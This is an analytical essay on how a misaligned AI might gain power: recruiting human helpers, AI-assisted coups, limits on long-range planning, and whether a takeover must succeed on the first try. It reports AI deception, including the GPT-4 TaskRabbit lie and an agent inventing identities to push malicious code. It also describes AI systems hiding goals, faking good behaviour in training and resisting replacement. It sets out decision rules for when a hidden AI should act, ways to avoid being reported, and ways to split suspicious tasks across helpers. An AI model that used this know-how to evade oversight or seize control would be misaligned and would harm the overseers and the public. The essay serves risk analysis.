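Asahara's followers believed in him, but most people who help someone gain power do so because they get something out of it. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder 2026) argues that most persuasion works this way. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to show him truthfully that it's in his interests. A good persuader is like a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell shares and earns a little on each transaction. The persuader learns what everyone wants, arranges deals that benefit them, and takes part of the gains as influence.

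Binder's main example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job had almost no formal power. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as tradable, and persuaded senators to swap seats so that more of them got the ones they wanted. He also traded votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many senators disliked or distrusted him, but they kept dealing with him because they benefited. Binder thinks an AI could do this on a much larger scale, because it could keep track of what far more people wanted.

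Such deals can leave everyone worse off even though each person gains by accepting. Suppose an AI needs small favors from 1,000 people, each favor raises its chance of taking over by 0.05 percentage points, and each person values avoiding a takeover at $10 million. Doing one favor costs that person $5,000 in added risk, so they should accept an offer of $10,000. But if all 1,000 accept, the chance of a takeover rises by 50 percentage points, and each person bears $5 million in added risk in return for $10,000. Anyone who refused alone would have reduced that risk by only $5,000.

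The argument is much weaker for people in important positions. If the head of security at a data center could raise the AI's chances by ten points, his price by the same reasoning would be $1 million, and he would be risking prison. He might do better by reporting the offer. The AI could promise him a share of the world instead, but once it had won it would have no need to keep the promise. A few people might accept anyway. Someone dying might want a cure, a ruler losing a war might have little left to lose, and some people think AI ought to replace humanity.

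Johnson's career shows a limit to how much influence favors can win. When he became vice president in 1961, he tried to keep presiding over the Democratic senators' meetings. Seventeen senators voted against this, including some who had worked closely with him for years, and he backed down. They had accepted his deals when he was a fellow senator, but they objected to his keeping that power after he left the Senate.

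Competition is another limit. Binder notes that rival AIs could make better offers, and that people might have their own AIs to check the terms. But he thinks a small lead might grow, because an AI that found better deals could use the proceeds to find still more. If the AI is no better at making deals than the best humans, that lead would have to come from the number of people it can deal with at once.

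### What AI systems have gotten people to do

AI agents can already hire people. The website RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets them post jobs and pay whoever does the work. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that, by the platform's own count, more than 776,000 people had signed up by July. Semafor describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that beer was low and paid a person to deliver more. Another advertisement offered $30 an hour for counting pigeons in Washington.

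It is often unclear whether the employer is an AI. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 jobs on the site two weeks after it opened. Software had posted about a third of them without using the ordinary web page, but a person could have been directing the software. The site labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all those using software, so workers could not reliably tell whether an AI was hiring them. Few of the jobs led to work. Of the 37 that the site listed as completed, 35 showed no worker in any of the available positions.

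Some of the jobs were shady, including opening accounts under false pretenses, impersonating someone, and checking out locations. The typical job on the site paid $25. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple filters that would have caught 52 suspicious posts with only one false alarm, but the site wasn't using anything like them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against generalizing from these figures without studies of other platforms.

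AI agents have also hired staff for longer jobs. Andon Labs runs a few small businesses with AI managers. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI managing its café advertised for a barista, read applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. Another AI hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs legally employs the shop workers and guarantees their pay, so they can rely on a human organization if the AI behaves strangely. A hidden AI would need a front company to give workers the same reassurance.

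In a test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the model told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight, to explain why it needed help with a puzzle designed to keep out bots. This is the best-known case of an AI deceiving a helper, but it is less impressive than it sounds. *The TaskRabbit example*, the testers' account published by ARC Evals, says that people had helped the model when it got stuck on things that seemed trivial.

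In a more serious case from 2026, an agent in a hacking test by AISI tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. Alspach's *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (2026) points out that nobody had told it to deceive people. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reports that models from two leading companies behaved this way.

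Humans have already shown that patience and ordinary social skill can win shared control of widely used software. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a small compression program that much of the internet relies on, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed its tired maintainer to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained that control and added a backdoor in February 2024. The plan very nearly succeeded, but a Microsoft engineer discovered the backdoor a month later because his logins were taking half a second too long.

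### People who act for an AI

Some people have done things for an AI without pay, but the evidence that the AI was pursuing anything is poor.

*Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on a lawsuit by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself in October 2025. The suit says that Gavalas came to believe Google's Gemini was his conscious wife, trapped in a warehouse, and that it sent him out armed to intercept a truck near Miami's airport. The truck never appeared. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, a chatbot got someone to prepare for violence without having a workable plan for him to carry out.

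*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 essay, describes a larger and stranger group, the many Reddit users who believed they had awakened a personality in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. These users posted the personality's manifestos, campaigned for its rights, and spread prompts meant to bring out similar personalities in other people's chatbots. The essay's author had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and some tens of thousands. Some of the personalities wrote plans for replacing civilization, which the author found very silly.

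This is one observer's impression of people who chose to post in public. Several readers doubted that the chatbots caused it. They suggested that people were feeding in their own half-formed ideas and getting them back amplified, or were trying to help what they took for a suffering being. Whatever the cause, users can start spreading a chatbot's messages without the chatbot having planned it.

The campaign to save GPT-4o is much better documented. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it for good in February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from the campaign on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined a sample of 1,482 posts and found that 402, or 27%, expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion. In other posts, users complained that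 the change had ruined the way they worked.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. There's no evidence that GPT-4o was trying to do this, but users liked it enough that their objections kept it available for about six months longer. That much time could matter a lot to an AI that was waiting for an opportunity. But these users were asking a company to keep a product they enjoyed, and they would probably have been much less willing to defend the model if it had been caught hacking into power stations.

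### What each helper costs

An AI risks being reported whenever it asks someone to do something plainly illegal. Suppose that each person it approaches has a 10% chance of agreeing, a 5% chance of reporting it, and an 85% chance of doing nothing. The AI then has a two-thirds chance of getting one recruit before anyone reports it, but only about a 13% chance of getting five. If the chance of each person reporting it were just 1%, its chance of getting five would be 62%.

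A report to the police would often do less damage to an AI than to a human recruiter. The police would be looking for an anonymous person on the internet, and the AI could carry on under another name. The AI would face a more serious risk if many reports described similar offers, or if the company running it searched its records for such offers.

Once a helper knows the plan, he can leak it, switch sides or raise his price, as Okazaki did with Asahara. The obvious solution is to tell helpers as little as possible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that AI agents could commit physical crimes through people they hire online, who might not realize what they were part of.

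Unwitting helpers can do serious harm. In February 2017, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. They said they thought they were filming a prank show. The North Koreans who hired them had paid them to practice similar pranks on strangers, so the attack resembled their earlier work.

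But the deception only had to last for a few seconds of contact, and the police arrested both women within days. Many of the jobs in a takeover can't look innocent for long. A technician told to disable the alarms at a data center will wonder why, and soldiers ordered to attack their own government will usually realize what they are doing. The AI could split a suspicious job into harmless-looking parts and give them to different people, which is why *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that hiring sites check combinations of tasks as well as single ones. An AI could avoid this check by using several sites, but somebody would still have to put the parts together.

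### A human leader with AI labor

Human plotters also depend on many people to cooperate, and AI could reduce that dependence by doing the work itself. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024, he needed soldiers to stop parliament from voting against it. Many of them moved slowly, and a special forces commander later testified that he hadn't carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. Parliament voted to end martial law within three hours of the declaration. If Yoon had been able to use robots that followed his orders, he might have stopped the vote.

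Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the need for other people's cooperation has long protected countries against coups, and that advanced AI could remove that need. AI systems could plan operations, watch opponents, write propaganda and keep the government running if officials resigned. Once armies used enough autonomous weapons, AI could replace soldiers as well. None of these systems would need superhuman political skill, because the coup's leader wouldn't have to win over the people the systems replaced.

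The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys him rather than the law. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to him, and if those models helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to outplan everyone else or design new weapons.

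In all three cases the AI could be doing exactly what the person controlling it wants. Solving alignment in that narrow sense would not prevent such a coup, and might make it easier, because a plotter would be reluctant to depend on systems that might disobey. Davidson and his coauthors want AI that refuses to help anyone seize power illegally, independent checks for secret loyalties, and rules that stop a small group from having sole control of the best systems.

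The leader would still depend on some people for a while. Soldiers and police do most of the physical work of controlling a country today, and drones need factories, fuel and repairs. He would also have to introduce loyal AI into the army without alarming the officers it would replace. But he would start with legal authority, a budget and public recognition, which a rogue AI would have to obtain.

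A misaligned AI could benefit from helping an ambitious leader stage a coup. It would only have to help him do what he already wanted, and he would have his own reasons to keep the plan secret and get rid of anyone who might object. Afterwards he would rely on the AI to command his forces and tell him what was happening, and few people would be left who could check its work or turn it off.

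## Does unpredictability limit what better long-range planning can achieve?

Putting an ambitious leader in power and then ruling through him could take years, and the plan would depend on elections, promotions, quarrels and accidents. Bostrom's AI can manage such plans because it is a superhuman strategist. Some researchers think that no planner, however intelligent, could foresee enough of these events to make a long and detailed plan reliable. If they are right, superhuman strategic skill would help an AI less than the takeover argument assumes, and an AI without it would be at less of a disadvantage.

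### How small errors grow

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so two almost identical starts soon lead to very different outcomes. The weather is the usual example. Detailed simulations of the atmosphere work well for a few days, but after about ten days their forecasts are less accurate than historical averages for the same place, as Heninger and Johnson explain in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023).

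If a measurement is wrong by δ₀ at the start, the error after a time *t* is roughly

δ(*t*) = δ₀ e^(λ*t*)

where λ is the rate at which errors grow. A forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

This time *T* is the prediction horizon. It grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the measurements, so better measurement soon stops helping much. If measuring to one part in a thousand gives a useful forecast for five days, a ten-day forecast needs one part in a million, and a twenty-day forecast needs one part in a trillion.

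Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out the horizon for a simplified pinball machine. A ball moves without friction among three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the next. Suppose its path is off to one side by a tiny distance *d*. It then hits the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least *d*/2 (with *d* in centimeters). The bounce doubles this angle. After the ball has traveled 5 cm to the next disk, the error is at least

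5 × 2 × *d*/2 = 5*d*

So the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, it reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, and nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk at all. Turning the calculation around gives the number of bounces that each level of precision buys:

| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimeter | 1.9 |
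| 1 micrometer | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometer | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometers (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely lets you predict only about 4.3 more bounces. Precision also has a physical limit, because quantum mechanics doesn't allow anyone, including a superintelligence, to know a ball's exact position and speed at the same time. Being cleverer doesn't help with the geometry either, because it is simple enough for a school student.

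Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. July in London will almost certainly be warmer on average than January, even though nobody knows whether it will rain there on a given day next July. Heninger and Johnson add that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed, though in some of these systems even the averages change unpredictably.

Human affairs often depend on very small things, though it is hard to prove that they are chaotic in the strict sense. The American presidential election of 2000 was decided by 537 votes in Florida, out of almost six million cast there. In 1998 a good forecaster could have said that the next president would be a Democrat or a Republican, but not which one.

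This unpredictability is enough to rule out the most fanciful schemes. In one story, an AI says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in his next conversation, which sets off a chain of events that ends with the AI in control of deadly factories. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls this ridiculous, but grants that few people's worries depend on it. It also argues that an AI couldn't perfect a message by testing it on an exact simulation of the listener, because parts of the brain behave chaotically and a simulation might go wrong within a second. That would rule out one route to superhuman persuasion, but not the method of the chatbots that out-argued champion debaters, which was mostly to give people a lot of facts.

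### Aided humans against a long-term planner

The best-known argument about AI risk based on unpredictability is in Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical and creative fields, including software engineering and hacking. But they distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from long-term goals, such as making a company as valuable as possible over ten years. People can't judge a ten-year strategy with much confidence until they have tried it, whereas they can judge a bridge design before anyone builds it.

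Barak and Edelman think skill helps less as the horizon gets longer. Simple rules are good enough for the easiest predictions, and a sophisticated forecaster can do much better on somewhat harder ones. Far enough ahead, so little is predictable that the sophisticated forecaster does hardly any better than a simple rule. So they expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive.

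Barak and Edelman also think an AI with long-term goals would compete against humans who have short-term AI to write their software, find their security flaws and analyze their options, not the unaided humans people usually picture. They suggest imagining two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They argue that people would lose control only if powerful AI with long-term goals were so much more useful in several key fields that anyone who stuck to short-term AI would fall badly behind.

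They give two further reasons to doubt this, one of which is trust. An adviser can explain that selling a product at a loss will win customers, and the company can check whether it does. But a strategy that makes sense only as a whole, like a chess sacrifice whose benefit appears 20 moves later, would require the company's board to follow the AI blindly for years.

The other reason is that long-range planning is hard to train. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. About 36% of its attempts will get through 20 steps, but fewer than 1% will get through 100, so on the longer task it will rarely get a reward to learn from. A company also can't replay the last ten years with a different strategy, the way a chess program can return to a position and try another move.

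AI Impacts thinks this argument needs a correction. Unpredictability reduces the benefit of a little more intelligence, but doing as well as possible at long-range planning can still take great skill, because good rules of thumb are hard to find. AI Impacts also doubts that aided humans could compete with a superintelligence, since humans are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. On this view, Barak and Edelman show that the gap between aided humans and a superintelligence is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

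The objection that unpredictability shrinks the returns to long-range planning skill matters less for an AI with human-level strategic ability, because the best human planners could match it at long range even if those returns never shrank.

### What Swedish test scores show about leaders

Barak and Edelman support their argument with the results of tests that Swedish men took when they entered military service. The results come from a study by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues. One standard deviation equals about 15 IQ points.

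| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Heads of companies with 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |

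Doctors scored higher than politicians and company heads, although the heads of large companies earned about three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman say that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, which they clearly don't.

Leaders' lower average scores could also reflect how they are chosen. Medical schools choose students largely by their grades, while voters and company boards also look for charm, energy and useful friends. AI Impacts points out that if people rarely have both exceptional intelligence and exceptional charisma, leaders will score lower on average than doctors, even if intelligence helps them a great deal.

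The table also shows that heads of larger companies scored higher. This doesn't fit the argument very well, since running a large company presumably involves more people and longer plans. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, a separate study of Swedish data, likewise found that CEOs' cognitive ability rises with their company's assets and their own pay, though the effect isn't very large.

The scores are decent evidence that a very high IQ is neither necessary nor sufficient for leading a country or company. They are much weaker evidence about strategic skill, which the test didn't measure. An AI that matched the best human strategists would by definition have whatever combination of abilities makes them good at strategy.

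### Steering instead of predicting

Good pinball players catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and sends it back to them, instead of trying to predict 12 bounces. Heninger describes this technique and concludes that players get better by avoiding the parts of the table where they can't predict the ball. His critics conclude instead that if skilled players can keep a ball in play for as long as they stay awake, the 12-bounce limit hardly limits their scores. One critic argued that fast reactions, good predictions and powerful interventions can substitute for each other. Fusion researchers, for example, use very fast magnetic controls to hold a turbulent plasma in place without predicting its motion far ahead.

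Heninger's own numbers show how much steering can help. Suppose a player could nudge the ball in mid-flight and measure its position to within a tenth of a millimeter. If the player corrected its path after every bounce, the error would grow to only about half a millimeter between corrections, and the player could keep playing indefinitely. If the player corrected it after every third bounce, the error would reach 1.25 cm. If the player waited until every fourth bounce, the error would reach more than 6 cm, and the player would lose control.

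The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied a similar question in *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021). In their model, a decision-maker keeps adjusting to a changing environment, and each adjustment has a cost. Good short-range forecasts can partly replace long-range ones. They can also be much more valuable than long-range ones, even if adjustment costs are high and the distant future is very uncertain.

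A misaligned AI could likewise revise its plan every week instead of trying to foresee everything at the start. But unlike someone steering a pinball, it would face opponents who were steering too. It would also have to keep its corrections secret. If it intervened once a week for five years, and each intervention had a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure would be about 93%. If it intervened less often, its plan would drift further off course. An AI already in power could steer openly, so unpredictability is a bigger obstacle to gaining control than to keeping it.

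Heninger's critics also point out that an AI only has to beat its rivals, not overcome the physical limits on prediction. Even a slight advantage can be decisive if there are enough chances to use it. Someone who wins 52% of even-money bets has about an 89% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets. But a takeover is more like a few large bets than a thousand small ones, and on a single bet a 52% chance is hardly better than a coin toss. An AI with human-level strategic skill wouldn't have even this advantage over the best human planners.

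Barak and Edelman assume that developers would build AI with long-term goals mainly because it was better at long-range planning. In another reply to them, a critic described two other ways such goals could arise. In the first, a company rewards an AI for code that seems to work, and the AI learns to hide faults. If the company finds the faults months later and trains the AI not to hide them, the AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to think further ahead about what people will eventually discover. In the second, an AI acquires some long-term goal by accident and then behaves well in training so that nobody changes it. The critic guessed that the first had about a 40% chance of becoming a serious problem, and the second about 25%.

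Neither process requires the AI to be good at long-range planning. Edelman answered that these accidents would have to happen extremely consistently to defeat the argument, since people could otherwise rely on the systems that turned out well. The critic agreed that occasional failures would be much better, but worried that people might not be able to tell which systems had turned out well. So an AI can still have a distant goal even though unpredictability limits how well it can pursue it.

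### How far ahead people and AI can forecast

Chaos affects people too, yet they still carry out plans that take decades, such as building subway systems. It is more useful to ask how much predictable structure a better planner could find that the best humans have missed, and forecasting tournaments provide some evidence on this.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected forecasts from nearly 300 experts over about two decades. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the experts' accuracy fell toward chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

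Skill matters a lot in shorter-range forecasting. Tetlock later identified a small group of exceptionally accurate amateurs, whom he called superforecasters. They predicted events 300 days away more accurately than ordinary forecasters predicted events 100 days away.

How far ahead people can predict also depends on the subject. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5 to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change.

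Little other evidence exists about forecasts this long, partly because people used to state them vaguely. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether this came true depends on how many users count as wide access. Long-range forecasters also get few chances to learn from their mistakes. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) adds that forecasters may learn the wrong habits from short-range practice. Expecting things to change slowly works well for next month but perhaps badly for the next 20 years.

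AI can now answer ordinary forecasting questions about as well as the best humans. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the best model on a test called ForecastBench scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

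The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, and the institute has to adjust for AI systems now answering different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with humans who stopped competing two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also acknowledges the problem.

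The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by having ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI bots at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score per question of a team of the best bots against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
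| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap between the professionals and the bots is far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters on social and political questions, a year after arguing that they couldn't compete.

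Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that AI should level off at or slightly above the level of the best humans if those humans are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. It's too early to tell whether this is happening. One hint comes from ForecastBench questions that already have a price on a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the market price they were given. The superforecasters and the best AI system came closest. The prices may have already captured most of what was predictable, or the forecasters may not have been good enough to improve on them.

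These tests also leave out much of what a planner needs to know. Most of their questions are about whether something will happen, but a planner needs to know what would happen *if* it did one thing and not another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts think it is still behind the top superforecasters. Researchers are now testing conditional forecasting with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

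Forecasts of AI have been poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. Politics may be even harder to foresee. According to Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast *What 2026 Looks Like* got most of its technical predictions right but most of its political and cultural ones wrong. An AI waiting for the best moment to seize power would need to predict how soon a stronger rival might appear and how governments would react, and it might be badly wrong about both.

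### Plans that need little foresight

Unpredictability makes an unbeatable AI schemer much less plausible, because it removes part of the reason to expect a superhuman strategist's long-range plans to work. Even a superintelligence probably couldn't know in 2027 which officials to befriend to have an ally as defense minister during a crisis in 2035.

Unpredictability hinders short or flexible plans much less. A coup can be over in a few hours, which leaves little time for small errors to grow, although about half of coups fail. Money, computing power and a reputation for reliability are useful in almost any future, so an AI could gather them without knowing how it would use them. It could also prepare for several kinds of crisis and wait for one to happen.

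Human revolutionaries have succeeded this way without being good forecasters. In January 1917 Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar abdicated in March, Lenin hurried back to Russia in April, and by November he was in power.

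## Would a takeover plan have to work the first time?

In July 1917, soldiers and workers who supported the Bolsheviks failed to bring down Russia's Provisional Government, and Lenin fled to Finland, but four months later he was in power. In a contest between humans and AI, though, an AI might not survive one failed attempt to take over, and humans might not survive one failure to align a dangerous AI.

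In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, Yudkowsky says humans must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. He expects that scientists would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. They can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, where failure is safe, but he thinks many problems will appear only in stronger ones.

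Some of his examples of a dangerous AI require extraordinary social skill, such as an AI that can treat people as "manipulable machinery". But he also counts an AI that could get onto the internet without permission and use hacked computers to build something smarter than itself. An AI with human-level social skill might manage that, so the first critical try could come before AI has superhuman cunning.

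Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) points out that how frightening it is to have only one try depends on how likely failure is. For example, people get only one try at finding out whether a new bottle of water contains a deadly poison, but the risk is low enough that they drink it. People have also succeeded at some very complex things the first time, such as landing on the Moon, because they could practice under similar but safer conditions. Carlsmith thinks the main worry is that such practice won't work for AI, for example because a misaligned AI may try to stop people from learning its motives. People also may not know when the critical try is happening.

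### The AI's side of the problem

Yudkowsky notes that an AI trying to destroy all the world's AI chips for its makers would not get a thousand failed tries, because people would notice. The same is true of an AI acting against its makers. If it failed, they could retrain or delete it and search other systems for the same goal. Yudkowsky expects a misaligned AI to avoid this by hiding its goals until it is nearly certain to win. An AI that plans no better than the best humans might never have such good odds.

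Human plotters sometimes recover from failure. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte tried to seize power in France in 1836 and again in 1840, escaped from prison, won the presidential election of 1848, and made himself sole ruler in a coup in 1851. He still wanted power after his imprisonment, but an AI whose attempt failed might no longer want it after being retrained.

The earlier rule for when a hidden AI should act is easier to apply if each outcome has its own value. Let *W* be the value the AI places on winning, *L* the value of ending up defeated (not the amount lost by failing, as before), and *C* the value of continuing to behave well. An attempt with a probability of success *p* is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so the AI should make it only if

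*p* > (*C* − *L*)/(*W* − *L*)

If *W* is 100, *L* is 0 and *C* is 20, the AI needs a better than 20% chance. Other invented values give very different answers:

| Situation | *W* | *L* | *C* | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| A newer model will probably replace it | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| It expects a better opportunity next year | 100 | 0 | 42 | 42% |
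| It has modest goals that a takeover would hardly help | 25 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| It wants a small gain and has a good excuse if caught | 25 | 18 | 20 | 29% |

In the second row, the AI thinks there is a 75% chance that a newer model will replace it before it achieves anything, which cuts *C* from 20 to 5. A gamble with a 10% chance of success is then worth taking. In the third row, the AI expects a 60% chance of success next year and a 70% chance of lasting that long, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42. An AI that expected to become almost unbeatable would put *C* close to 100, which is why a future superhuman strategist might be so patient.

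An AI that is about to be replaced doesn't always have a reason to attempt a takeover that will probably fail. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* describes an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which knows that engineers will shut it down at the end of the year. If it can make 100,000 paperclips in its one factory before then, and its chance of taking over is tiny, it does best to keep the factory running. An AI that expected its replacement to share its goals would also lose less by being replaced.

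The last row of the table shows a weakness in the claim that an AI gets only one try. An agent caught with access it shouldn't have may look like a faulty product, and its makers may fix the fault without suspecting a plan. An AI could make many small attempts like this. An open attempt to seize power would be much harder to dismiss as a fault.

### How small mistakes add up

A plan with many steps can fail even if each one is easy. If each of 100 steps works 99% of the time and any failure ruins the plan, the plan succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

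This assumes that nobody ever fixes a mistake. Suppose the AI notices and repairs some of its mistakes before they do any harm. These are the chances of getting through 100 steps:

| Mistakes repaired | Each step works 95% of the time | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| Half | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| Nine in ten | 61% | 90% | 99% |

Fixing nine out of ten mistakes helps as much as making only a tenth as many. So the steps of a long plan don't have to be nearly perfect if the planner checks its work and has time to correct it.

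But a hidden AI can't repair a mistake that reveals what it is doing. Suppose only 10 of the 100 steps could expose it, and it repairs every mistake in the other 90. If those 10 steps each work 99% of the time, the plan has about a 90% chance of succeeding. If they each work 90% of the time, it has about a 35% chance. A 90% success rate per step seems more realistic for steps such as recruiting a guard or taking over a weapons system, since other people would be trying to stop them. An AI would be better off with a plan that has few steps like these, even if the plan were longer.

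### First attempts by people

The project researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has assembled the largest collection of data on complex human plans. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, covers more than 16,000 projects, from railways to computer systems. About 48% stayed within budget, 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

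These figures make planners look worse than they are. Most of the projects were eventually useful, and the Sydney Opera House is one of the world's most famous buildings though it took 14 years to build instead of the planned four. Promoters also tend to understate costs to get a project approved, which an AI planning for itself would have no reason to do.

However, delay would hurt an AI more than it would hurt a builder. A builder can ask for more time and money, but an AI that fell behind would have to stay hidden for longer. If it had a 10% chance of exposure each year, it would have a 73% chance of staying undetected through a three-year plan, but only a 53% chance if the plan took six years.

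Flyvbjerg also found that practice matters. Nuclear power plants cost on average more than twice their budgets, whereas solar farms went only about 1% over, which he attributes partly to building them from many identical parts, since workers get better with every panel. An AI could practice writing malicious code or running a business in much the same way, but it couldn't practice overthrowing a real government.

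Some first attempts go almost perfectly. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope had 344 points where a single failure could have ruined the mission, and it would be too far from Earth to repair. If each point had been 99% reliable, the telescope would have had only a 3% chance of working. For a 90% chance, each needed to be about 99.97% reliable. Everything worked after the launch in December 2021, but this took years of testing, during which screws and washers came loose from the sunshield. The telescope cost about $10 billion and launched 14 years later than first planned, even though nobody was trying to sabotage it.

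Military raids are closer to what an AI would face, because they depend on surprise and have opponents. In April 1980 the United States sent eight helicopters to rescue hostages in Tehran. The mission needed six, but three broke down or turned back, and the commanders called it off. A helicopter then hit a transport plane, killing eight Americans. Iran scattered the hostages, which made a second raid much harder. In 2011 one of the helicopters carrying American troops to Osama bin Laden's house crashed on arrival. The troops finished the raid anyway, because they had rehearsed it on a full-size model and had brought spare helicopters.

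So people can make complex plans work the first time if they can rehearse thoroughly or keep enough in reserve. An AI could rehearse in simulations, but its rehearsals would be only as good as its understanding of how people would react.

### AI reliability on long tasks

The best-known measurements of AI on long tasks come from METR, which times human experts on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and then has AI agents attempt them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. The 80% horizon is the equivalent length for an 80% chance.

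When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A secret plan would often need to be much more reliable than 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through GPT-5's two figures, gives a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. Horizons have doubled about every four months, so the best models of December 2026 might have a 99% horizon of about eight minutes.

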